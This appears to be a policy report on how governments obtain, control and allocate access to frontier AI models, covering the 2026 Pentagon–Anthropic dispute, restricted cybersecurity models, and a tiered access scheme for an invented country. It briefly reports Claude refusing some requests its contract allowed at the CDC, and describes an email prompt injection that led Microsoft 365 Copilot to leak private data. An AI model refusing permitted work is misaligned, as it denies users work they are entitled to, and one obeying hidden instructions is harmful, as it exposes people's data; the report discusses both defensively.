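These controls matter more in a ministry than in a testing company, because a ministry may have 20,000 accounts where a testing company has ten. Other controls need changing. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which also makes sense for officials, but the ministry should keep the logs itself if the work is sensitive. A short window of access suits a two-week test but would be useless to a benefits office. Rules on retraining the model or reporting newly discovered dangerous abilities are mostly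 irrelevant to an official summarising letters.

The letters themselves can be dangerous, wherever the model runs. In early 2025 researchers at Aim Security Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an outsider steal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot followed. FedRAMP authorisation, a German operator or a sealed chip would not by itself prevent this, since reading such documents is the model's ordinary work. An isolated network would keep the stolen data from getting out, but a benefits office has to write back to people. The office can limit the damage by giving the model access to one claimant's file at a time, so that a malicious letter can expose only that person's records.

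## Who sets the terms of use, the provider or the government?

The contract for a securely hosted model may still forbid something an agency wants to do. In early 2026 a disagreement over two forbidden uses ended the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic, whose models it was running on classified networks. The US government could order Anthropic to cut off every foreign customer, and did so that June, but its own military still depended on terms the company had written.

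### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the most detailed public account. From March 2025 the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding on each target.

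At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

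On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be calling Claude too dangerous to use in one case and essential in the other.

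Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo on the risk it posed, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

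### The government's case

Voters can remove a president but not an AI company's board. If Congress has allowed a use of force or a kind of intelligence work, a supplier that forbids it overrules people who answer to the public. The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

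Officials also had a practical worry, that the software might not work when they needed it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to do that during an attack. Michael began to doubt whether the software would keep working after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

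Once the government had accepted that Anthropic couldn't interfere with a model already in use, its remaining concern was that the company might train its own moral and policy views into the next version. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, including those that agree to all lawful uses. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It also has new versions tested before approving them, although tests can miss problems.

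A model can also refuse work that its contract allows. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. A clause permitting all lawful uses would not have prevented those refusals. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nobody accused the company of sabotage.

### Anthropic's case

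Anthropic objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how the models fail, and that it was not questioning how the military conducts its operations. An aircraft manufacturer makes a similar kind of judgement when it sets a maximum load, and few people would say this gives it a veto over the air force.

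The objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. In a public statement in February, Amodei pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each purchase may be harmless, but a model can combine the records into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population at once. Lawmakers had not written the existing rules with that in mind, so "all lawful uses" would permit it.

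Anthropic has a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance, because it has evidence about its own models that the Pentagon lacks. It may well be right that there is a gap in surveillance law, but a company has no special authority to fill it. Its refusal also did little to stop the Pentagon from using AI for either purpose, since Hegseth had other suppliers who raised no such concerns.

The Pentagon's assurance that existing rules were enough is also weak. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said its contract cited the surveillance and weapons rules as they then stood, so that loosening them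 later would not loosen the contract. Amodei dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans. This matters to foreign governments because the same policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, which may include information about their citizens.

### The rulings so far

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The table compares the two rulings. Its account of the appeals court ruling comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length.

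| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Legal test | Could an "adversary" sabotage or subvert the system? | Could "any person" manipulate the product so as to deny its function? |
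| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside | Two of three judges upheld it |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views |
| Latest position | In effect when the other court ruled | In effect; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin also cited the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

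The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the 2018 law. It also held that the Pentagon could not keep using a model "trapped in amber" and would need new versions trained by Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

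Neither court held that Anthropic must supply Claude for all lawful uses, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The lawsuits concern what the government may do, beyond switching suppliers, to a company that refuses to allow all lawful uses. Lin's ruling removed the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which mattered a great deal to the company, but the 2018 designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

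Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

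### The proposed procurement terms and NSPM-11

In March, shortly after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed similar terms for its AI contracts. Suppliers would give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose. The draft would also stop a system from refusing a request because of its supplier's own policies. Taken literally, this could prohibit the filters that block dangerous biology questions, so a supplier might need a separate version of its model for government.

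These terms were still a proposal in late June, when HSF Kramer thought they could take effect in late summer or early autumn. It is unclear whether a final version has followed. Hegseth's January instruction did not depend on the proposal and applied to Pentagon contracts from the start.

In June 2026 the president also issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which calls for diverse suppliers and operational control. Such a memorandum directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, but a later president can withdraw it. It can't change a contract that a company has already signed, and it binds suppliers only once agencies put its aims into their contracts.

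Complete control over use can conflict with having several suppliers. An agency that insists on such control will lose any supplier that keeps even one restriction, and only a few companies make frontier models. If the remaining suppliers accept identical terms, the agency has a backup if one fails, but none of them will tell it that a model is unfit for a particular job.

### Contract terms that could settle such disputes

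Governments and suppliers can avoid a dispute like this one in several ways. The last column gives a judgement of how much each could have helped the Pentagon and Anthropic.

| Device | What it protects | What it costs | In this dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed list of uses | Both sides' expectations | Slow negotiation and arguments over borderline cases | They had one until the Pentagon wanted it replaced |
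| Independent review | Each side from the other's reading of the contract | Security-cleared reviewers, and some delay | It could have replaced the call to Anthropic |
| Notice before policy changes | The agency's planning | A slower response to new kinds of misuse | Little help, since the customer wanted the change |
| Escrow or locally held weights | Continued use after a break | Secure machines, an ageing model and a risk of theft | The Pentagon already ran copies that Anthropic couldn't reach |
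| Second supplier | Continuity and bargaining power | Duplicate contracts, security checks and testing | It let the Pentagon leave, though not quickly |

A list of prohibited uses needs definitions that ordinary officials can apply. For example, it is unclear whether "mass surveillance" includes a tax office running a model over every citizen's return to look for fraud. The contract could allow this for tax records alone and forbid combining them with purchased location data. It should also specify who decides unforeseen cases.

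A reviewer could work without delaying an emergency response, as judges do under Britain's rules on interception warrants. A minister's warrant normally needs a judge's approval before it takes effect. In urgent cases the minister can act first, and a judge must review the decision within three working days. An AI contract could let an agency go ahead with a disputed use in an emergency but require it to stop if the reviewer later ruled against it. That would let a commander act quickly, but it wouldn't resolve a supplier's objection that the model might kill the wrong person, because a later ruling can't undo a death. The parties would have to agree on lethal uses in advance.

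Notice matters more to a civilian agency that relies on a hosted service. If the provider gave ninety days' warning of a stricter policy and kept the old version available in the meantime, a public health laboratory would have time to test its work and find an alternative. The provider would want an exception for newly discovered dangers, and the agency should make sure it is narrow.

With escrow, a trusted third party holds an encrypted copy of the weights and releases it on agreed conditions, such as the provider's bankruptcy or refusal to renew. Escrow protects against losing access but does not remove refusals already trained into the model.

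A second supplier is useful only if the agency has practised switching. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. About a week after that deadline, 90% of its classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The Pentagon expected to move the rest within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The world's richest military needed more than six months, so a small country's interior ministry should not expect to switch in two weeks.

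Most governments have far less power over a supplier than Washington does. Belgium could not compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and threatening to stop using it would put little pressure on the company. A dependent state should therefore agree on permitted uses with the provider before it builds anything important on the model. A second supplier is probably its best investment, because it helps if the provider changes its policy, the provider's government intervenes or the model gets worse.

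### Who can inspect how an agency uses a model

Neither side of this dispute directly represents the people an agency might watch or target. A clause allowing all lawful uses protects them only if someone outside the agency can find out what the agency is doing and whether that is lawful. Very few outsiders can do this when the agency uses a restricted model on a classified network.

Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had no direct way to tell whether anyone was breaking its two rules. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Checking compliance therefore falls to the agency's inspector general and the committees of Congress, who can hold security clearances but need to know what to ask for. The law required Hegseth to notify Congress about the designation. His letters did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon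 had considered, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record showing that it had considered any.

Journalists and citizens have access to less information. American agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The freedom of information law lets officials withhold classified material and suppliers' trade secrets, and a contract for a restricted model may contain both. Europeans can't rely on the AI Act for this information either, because it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes.

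Secrecy also affects what officials treat as lawful. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret court that accepted a broad reading of the Patriot Act. The public learned of this only through a leak in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised it. Before the leak, an official who asked whether the programme was lawful would have been told that it was. A supplier's ban on mass surveillance might have given someone a reason to object earlier, but only if the supplier had known about the programme.

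Much of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's use of Claude, including the permission for offensive cyber operations, comes from court papers in Anthropic's lawsuit. The public can't count on similar disclosures in the future, because a company that accepts the government's terms has no reason to sue, and one that objects may prefer to negotiate quietly.

Agencies could publish more without helping an enemy. A yearly report could list the kinds of work a model does, the legal basis for each, the number of staff with access and the number of serious errors or breaches. It could also include the usage terms, since publishing a rule against mass surveillance wouldn't expose any operation. The detailed evidence would have to stay secret, but an inspector with security clearance who doesn't report to the agency's leadership could sample the logs, starting with the prompts that received the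 highest risk scores.

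## Which public bodies, research centres and firms should be admitted?

Any scheme for restricted models needs a rule for choosing its users. The disputes of 2026 suggest six possible tests, and relying on only one would lead to some bad mistakes.

| Test | Who might wrongly get in | Who might wrongly be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A domestic criminal | A Canadian expert who defends a power grid |
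| Sector | A bank with no staff to fix what it finds | A small firm that makes control equipment for power stations |
| Harm if the body fails | A large hospital group that can't keep its logins safe | A supplier nobody had recognised as critical |
| Ability to protect the model | A well-guarded company that mainly wants a lead over its rivals | A town's water utility |
| Ability to act on findings | A skilled contractor working for a hostile state | A council that runs old software |
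| Legal accountability | A regulated firm whose government could demand its login | A volunteer who maintains software that millions use |

### Nationality

The US order of 12 June restricted access by nationality alone. Christakis objects in *The Anthropic episode* that it shut out French and British experts who protect critical infrastructure but did nothing to stop an American cybercriminal. The article quotes a former US official who called the policy "absurd" because the US let companies sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States.

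Christakis, a legal scholar in Grenoble, also offers the most convincing explanation of the rule. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everybody, including Americans. Export control was the strongest law they could use immediately, and it applies only to foreigners. The main emergency powers act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. If this is right, officials did not choose nationality to identify dangerous users, and the order is no reason to use nationality as the test in a permanent scheme.

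Jurisdiction provides a better security argument. American police can arrest an American who misuses a model, whereas a foreign company's government may protect it or order it to hand over its access. This risk depends on where an organisation operates and who controls it, and very little on its employees' nationality. A list of approved organisations in allied countries would reduce the risk and still admit the French grid expert. Even then, allies might not get equal treatment. In the spring, Japan gained access to Mythos while Europe remained excluded, according to Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*.

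A firm's nationality is also a poor guide to whether its failure would hurt the country. Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, recalls the 2023 ransomware attack on the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The attack disrupted trading in US government bonds, and the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. Washington would have good reason not to give Mythos to a Chinese state-owned bank, but it could let an approved American firm use Mythos to test the branch's systems and pass on the findings.

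### Sector and harm

Admitting only bodies in critical sectors would exclude firms that those bodies depend on, although the test would be easy to apply because governments already keep lists of such sectors. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in software that encrypts internet connections. Companies that ran their own web servers could repair it quickly. Those that had bought industrial control systems or firewalls containing the software had to wait weeks for the manufacturer's update, and some manufacturers had gone out of business. A scheme limited to power companies would have excluded the manufacturers whose updates those companies needed.

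Judging applicants by the harm that an attack on them would cause is closer to the purpose of restricting access, but that harm is hard to predict. The ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 led to panic buying of petrol across the American South, and the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause shortages. If they misjudged the effect of their own attack, officials assessing applications could also misjudge how much harm an attack would cause.

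Counting how many people an attack could affect also favours large countries. Anthropic estimated in June that, for most of its partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. No Belgian hospital or ministry could reach that figure, because Belgium has only about 12 million inhabitants. A fairer test would measure what share of a country's people rely on the service and how long they could manage without it.

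### Banks

Large banks would pass both tests, but in spring 2026 their access depended mostly on where they were based. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named as a launch member of Project Glasswing. Several other large US banks got Mythos shortly afterwards, and Anthropic planned to admit European banks "soon", according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (21 April 2026).

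Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, wanted European governments to press both Anthropic and the Trump administration for access, as it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports.

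On 4 May, euro-area finance ministers asked for access for European companies and for reliable information, because officials were judging the risk from rumours, according to Bloomberg's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Spain's minister, Carlos Cuerpo, suggested using the AI Act to obtain access. The European Commission had a more modest aim. Its economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, spoke of giving companies the chance to have their systems tested, according to Bloomberg's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026). Companies could do this without having an account.

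The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. By mid-May, large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, while euro-area banks still had no access to it. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, told euro-area banks that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" (Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026)). Anthropic also agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators (Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026)). The briefing would help regulators understand the threat, but banks could not use it to search their own code.

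The ECB couldn't give banks access to Mythos, so it told them to prepare without it. It met them in late May and wrote to their chief executives on 7 July. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with faster patching, better monitoring and checks on its suppliers. It encourages the careful use of AI tools but doesn't discuss how banks could get access to restricted ones. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes the same gap in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks to manage cyber risk but gives them no right to a tool like Mythos.

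Euro-area banks still lacked the restricted models in July, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Reports on British banks conflict. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* stated in early June that British financial institutions had recently gained access, but *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers, Reuters) reported on 14 July that British banks could not use it. By the autumn any bank could apply to Anthropic's verification program, but testing interbank transfer systems requires the top tier, where the US government has a say in access.

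### Competition between firms

A bank that learns of its weaknesses first can plan when to repair them, while a rival may have to repair its own during an attack. The bank may also have fewer outages and pay less for emergency help, and its staff gain practice with a tool that competitors haven't seen. Elderson argues that a bank's ability to compete depends partly on customers trusting it to keep working.

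Anthropic's terms limited this advantage in 2026 by allowing only cybersecurity use. Banks' shared software also limited it, because when one bank gets a supplier to fix a flaw, the fix protects the others too.

The distortion is probably greater among security companies, because they sell the service of finding flaws. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch members of Glasswing. A European competitor bidding for the same contract in May did not have the model and could not tell its customer when it would get access.

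A scheme could reduce the advantage that admitted firms gain over their competitors by admitting direct competitors on the same day. In the euro area, it could start with the 109 banks in the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. However, admitting 109 banks would create far more logins to steal than admitting five. If the developer thinks that too risky, it could admit a few banks on condition that they promptly report flaws in shared software to its maker, which could then fix them for everyone.

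### Security, repairs and accountability

A thief would gain much more from stealing a dedicated copy of a model than from stealing a login to a hosted one, so a single security standard for all applicants would be either too strict for hosted access or too weak for dedicated copies.

Even strong organisations may struggle to act on what a model finds. In June 2026, banks still had not dealt with more than a quarter of the weaknesses revealed by the ECB's 2024 stress test. AFME, the lobby group for Europe's large financial firms, asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks because they took up specialists needed for AI-related repairs. The ECB postponed an IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and promised to consider other changes case by case. Banks have their own reasons to dislike inspections, but a shortage of specialists would also limit what they could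 do with Mythos. A scheme could ask applicants how quickly they fixed the last ten serious flaws they knew about, because past repairs are harder to exaggerate than plans.

Legal accountability is useful because a regulated bank, for example, faces penalties if it misuses a model. But many firms pay little for the harm they do to others. Murphy and Stone point out that companies are rarely liable when criminals misuse leaked customer data. They propose letting people sue a firm that loses their data by failing to follow reasonable security practices. A strict accountability test would also exclude volunteers who maintain important software without a company's backing. A foundation could vouch for them and take responsibility for the account.

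### Small hospitals, councils and utilities

Murphy and Stone call organisations with old software, few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff cybersecurity training in the previous year.

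Many such organisations avoided the consequences of this because skilled attackers were scarce. An attack took human work at almost every stage, so criminals concentrated on victims likely to pay. Cheap AI labour makes less profitable victims worth attacking. It also shortens the time available to fix flaws. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from their public descriptions and the history of the code.

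Such an organisation's main problem is installing fixes that already exist, and a better model would not solve it. The credit agency Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security when attackers got in through an old server that its security staff had overlooked. AI could have helped find that server, but only after someone had connected it to Equifax's unusual mix of systems.

The paper also draws on work by Garfinkel and Dafoe on who gains when attackers and defenders both spend more. When both spend little, further spending tends to favour the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender missed, but once both spend a lot, it favours the defender, who can find nearly all the flaws. A bank may be close to the point where more searching starts to favour the defender, but a town council is probably far below it.

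For these bodies, a scheme should assess how much their systems need testing separately from whether they are competent to operate the model. Most admission rules combine the two. A small hospital, for example, should rank high on need even though it shouldn't have an account.

### Direct access, national agencies and shared platforms

Direct access suits organisations with their own security engineers, who know the systems, can test them at any time and do not have to reveal weaknesses to an outsider. For this reason, The Next Web expected the financial sector to push for its own access instead of relying on ENISA.

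A national cybersecurity agency could test everyone else's systems. Murphy and Stone similarly recommend that governments provide or subsidise security audits for organisations that lack expertise. The American agency CISA already scans the internet-facing systems of thousands of organisations for free, but these scans look for known weaknesses from the outside. Testing internal systems with a frontier model would take much more work, because someone has to arrange access, check the results and explain the repairs.

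An agency could easily become a bottleneck. If it had 20 analysts, each dealing with one organisation a week for 45 weeks a year, it would handle 900 organisations a year. Germany has more than 10,000 municipalities, so visiting each once would take over eleven years. The agency would do better to start with products that many municipalities buy. If five suppliers provide most municipalities' tax software, testing five products would help thousands of municipalities, particularly where the supplier hosts the software and can install fixes directly.

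The testing platform that ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre plan to run would suit a mid-sized grid operator that has engineers but no safe place to experiment. It would do little for a small hospital, which has no access key of its own and may not be able to build a copy of its systems to test. If ENISA held a shared licence and lent engineers along with the machines, the platform could serve small hospitals too.

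### Research centres

Tests designed for banks and hospitals work badly for research centres, which have different needs. A university's AI group ranks low on the harm from losing access, because the loss would not cut off anyone's electricity. But the group may still discover a drug, or a weakness that matters to every other user.

Some research uses models at a volume that small grants of credits don't cover. If a team of chemists wanted Claude Fable 5.2 to read 100,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each and write 500 tokens about each one, it would cost $8,000 for the input and $2,000 for the output. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits. Research on agents costs even more per result. AISI paid $85 for one long attempt on a simulated network, so $1,000 would cover eleven attempts.

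Other scientists can't reproduce a result if the model behind it is no longer available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers for a time. A research contract should name the exact version of the model and keep it available until others have had time to repeat the work.

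Some researchers may need access to a model with reduced safeguards. A virologist, for example, may need help that the public version blocks. A safety researcher needs to run experiments both with and without the safeguards, and may also need to see the model's internal activity. Anthropic's verification program relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not help the virologist.

Developers can fairly ask for advance warning before researchers publish a dangerous finding, but they shouldn't be able to suppress findings that embarrass them. A fixed delay, like the 90 days customary for software flaws, would give developers that warning without letting them block publication. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend accounts or take legal action over good-faith safety research.

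Public programmes have mostly given scientists computing power and only limited access to closed models. When the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects, and Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change. American government scientists have since had better access. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to research at the 17 national laboratories. A university biologist outside those laboratories gets much less from the mission.

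Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, offers safety researchers grants of up to £1 million, plus cloud computing. In autumn 2025 the EU promised €600 million for scientists' access to computing and began a €107 million pilot, RAISE, to pool computing, data and expertise.

Computing grants suit research on open-weight models. Kimi K3 needs about 32 chips of the generation in Isambard-AI, less than 1% of the machine. Researchers can keep the same weights for years, look inside the model and publish without asking anyone's permission. But they can't use Kimi K3 to show that Mythos 5.2 is safe. For that, a public programme would have to negotiate access to closed models for its grant holders and write the conditions above into the agreement.

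### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Toh and Jain propose a general scheme of three tiers, which regulators would run in place of developers.

| Tier | Intended use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and training, with deliberately limited models | Open weights and anonymous use are acceptable |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research, development and business, below the frontier | Registration, identity checks and monitoring increase with capability |
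| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems, for work such as defence, finance and critical infrastructure | Vetted organisations only, with logging and revocation; no public weights |

A regulator would rate each AI system from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

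*T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)*

A system rated 2, 3, 2 and 2 would therefore be in Tier 3. The proposal also sets a ceiling on how widely anyone may share a system, *X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)*, where X runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anyone may download it). The ceiling B falls as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. The paper gives no numbers for B, so regulators would have to decide how steeply it falls.

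The proposal rightly separates what a system can do from who may use it, but its tiers classify systems, while the hard cases in 2026 were about users. JPMorganChase and BNP Paribas would both apply for the same Tier 3 model for the same purpose. The paper says regulators should consider legitimate need, responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but it doesn't rank these criteria or say how to treat a foreign applicant.

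Because hospitals are critical infrastructure, even a modest model that a small hospital used to search its network for flaws could end up in Tier 3. The hospital would then have to pass the strictest vetting to use a tool that a shop could use with an ordinary registration. The rule makes sense for a system that controls ventilators, but not for one that checks whether last month's updates are installed.

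Taking the highest rating would also put many ordinary products in the top tier. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. A system that works for long periods with authority to act on its own is rated level 3, which pushes it towards Tier 3. Many coding agents already work this way, so thousands of software companies might need vetting. Fable 5.2 would probably be in Tier 3 on capability alone, although Anthropic sells it to the public.

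Toh and Jain treat access for auditors and safety testers as a separate class that cuts across the upper two tiers, so a university would not have to qualify on the same terms as a bank. Access is harder for other researchers, such as a virologist, because Tier 2 is for research but excludes the most capable models. Anyone who needed those would have to apply for Tier 3 as part of a vetted organisation. The paper does not set out rights to a given volume of use, to stable model versions or to publish results.

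The scheme also depends on developers' cooperation. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking, which would put it in Tier 3, yet anyone can download it. The paper acknowledges that some developers will publish their weights anyway. It proposes that national AI safety institutes certify the tiers, which they can do only if developers provide the models early enough. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, so it could not have assigned the model a tier in time.

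## A tiered access scheme worked through for one country

A small state that depends on foreign AI models can't tell Anthropic or OpenAI whom to serve, but it can decide which of its own offices and firms use those models, for what work, and what they do when access stops. The example here is an invented country, Aldria, with ten million people, no frontier developer and good relations with the United States. Its staff numbers, workloads, deadlines and salaries are also invented, but the prices and the foreign companies' rules are real except where marked as assumptions.

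### Lessons from other licences

Aldria bases its approvals on American rules for dangerous pathogens. American laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola or other listed pathogens must register, and the FBI separately checks each person who will have access. Both approvals last at most three years, and laboratories must report any theft or loss immediately. Aldria also approves both the organisation and each user, because a sound organisation can employ an unsuitable person. Its approvals last only one year because models change much faster than pathogens.

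Nuclear regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a plant will run safely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests asking developers for something similar before they train a very large model. Aldria asks some users for a two-page version covering the systems they will test, who can authorise a test and how they would stop one that went wrong.

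These precedents fit AI imperfectly. A laboratory can detect a theft by counting its vials, but copying a login removes nothing, so Aldria has to rely on logs. Software also spreads easily. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the knowledge spread anyway and that most of the controls were gone by 2000. Aldria therefore doesn't try to license open-weight models, which its citizens can download.

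### The four tiers

An Access Office with 60 staff runs the first three tiers. Evaluators answer to a separate board, so the people who buy a model don't control the people who test it.

| | Tier 1: general public administration | Tier 2: sensitive administration and strategic firms | Tier 3: security agencies and vetted defenders | Tier 4: evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (invented) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 150 | 20 |
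| Model | A mid-priced public model, such as GPT-6 Sol | The best public model, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber, with fewer cybersecurity safeguards | New models, before release where possible, with safeguards on and off |
| Hosting | Provider's service, processed in the region | The same, plus state-owned machines for files that can't go abroad | Provider's service in a separate workspace; a local model for secret files | Developer's test environment |
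| Identity checks | Work login with a second factor | Physical security key and a managed device | The same, plus a background check and a named seat | The same, plus a declaration of interests |
| Logging | Usage totals; content only after an alert | Employer keeps full logs for a year | Provider and employer both keep logs; weekly review | Every session, with an agreed deletion date |
| Permitted uses | Drafting, translation, coding; no final decisions about a person's rights | Casework, fraud checks, engineering; no control of live equipment | Finding and proving flaws in systems whose owner has agreed in writing | Testing models and safeguards; publication after a fixed delay |
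| Reviewer | Each ministry | Access Office | Access Office and national cyber agency, then the provider | Independent board and the developer |
| Grounds for removal | Sharing a login; entering secret files | Failing the security standard; undeclared uses | Testing without permission; failing to report a flaw | Leaking results; hiding a conflict of interest; using access after the project ends |

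Aldria can't grant anyone access to Mythos 5.2, so its approval for tier 3 is only evidence that a firm can show Anthropic. To strengthen that evidence, Aldria passes a law that forbids its agencies to demand a firm's login, because Anthropic is concerned about compelled access. It also publishes its register of critical infrastructure, because Anthropic can complete its reviews faster when it can check public records independently.

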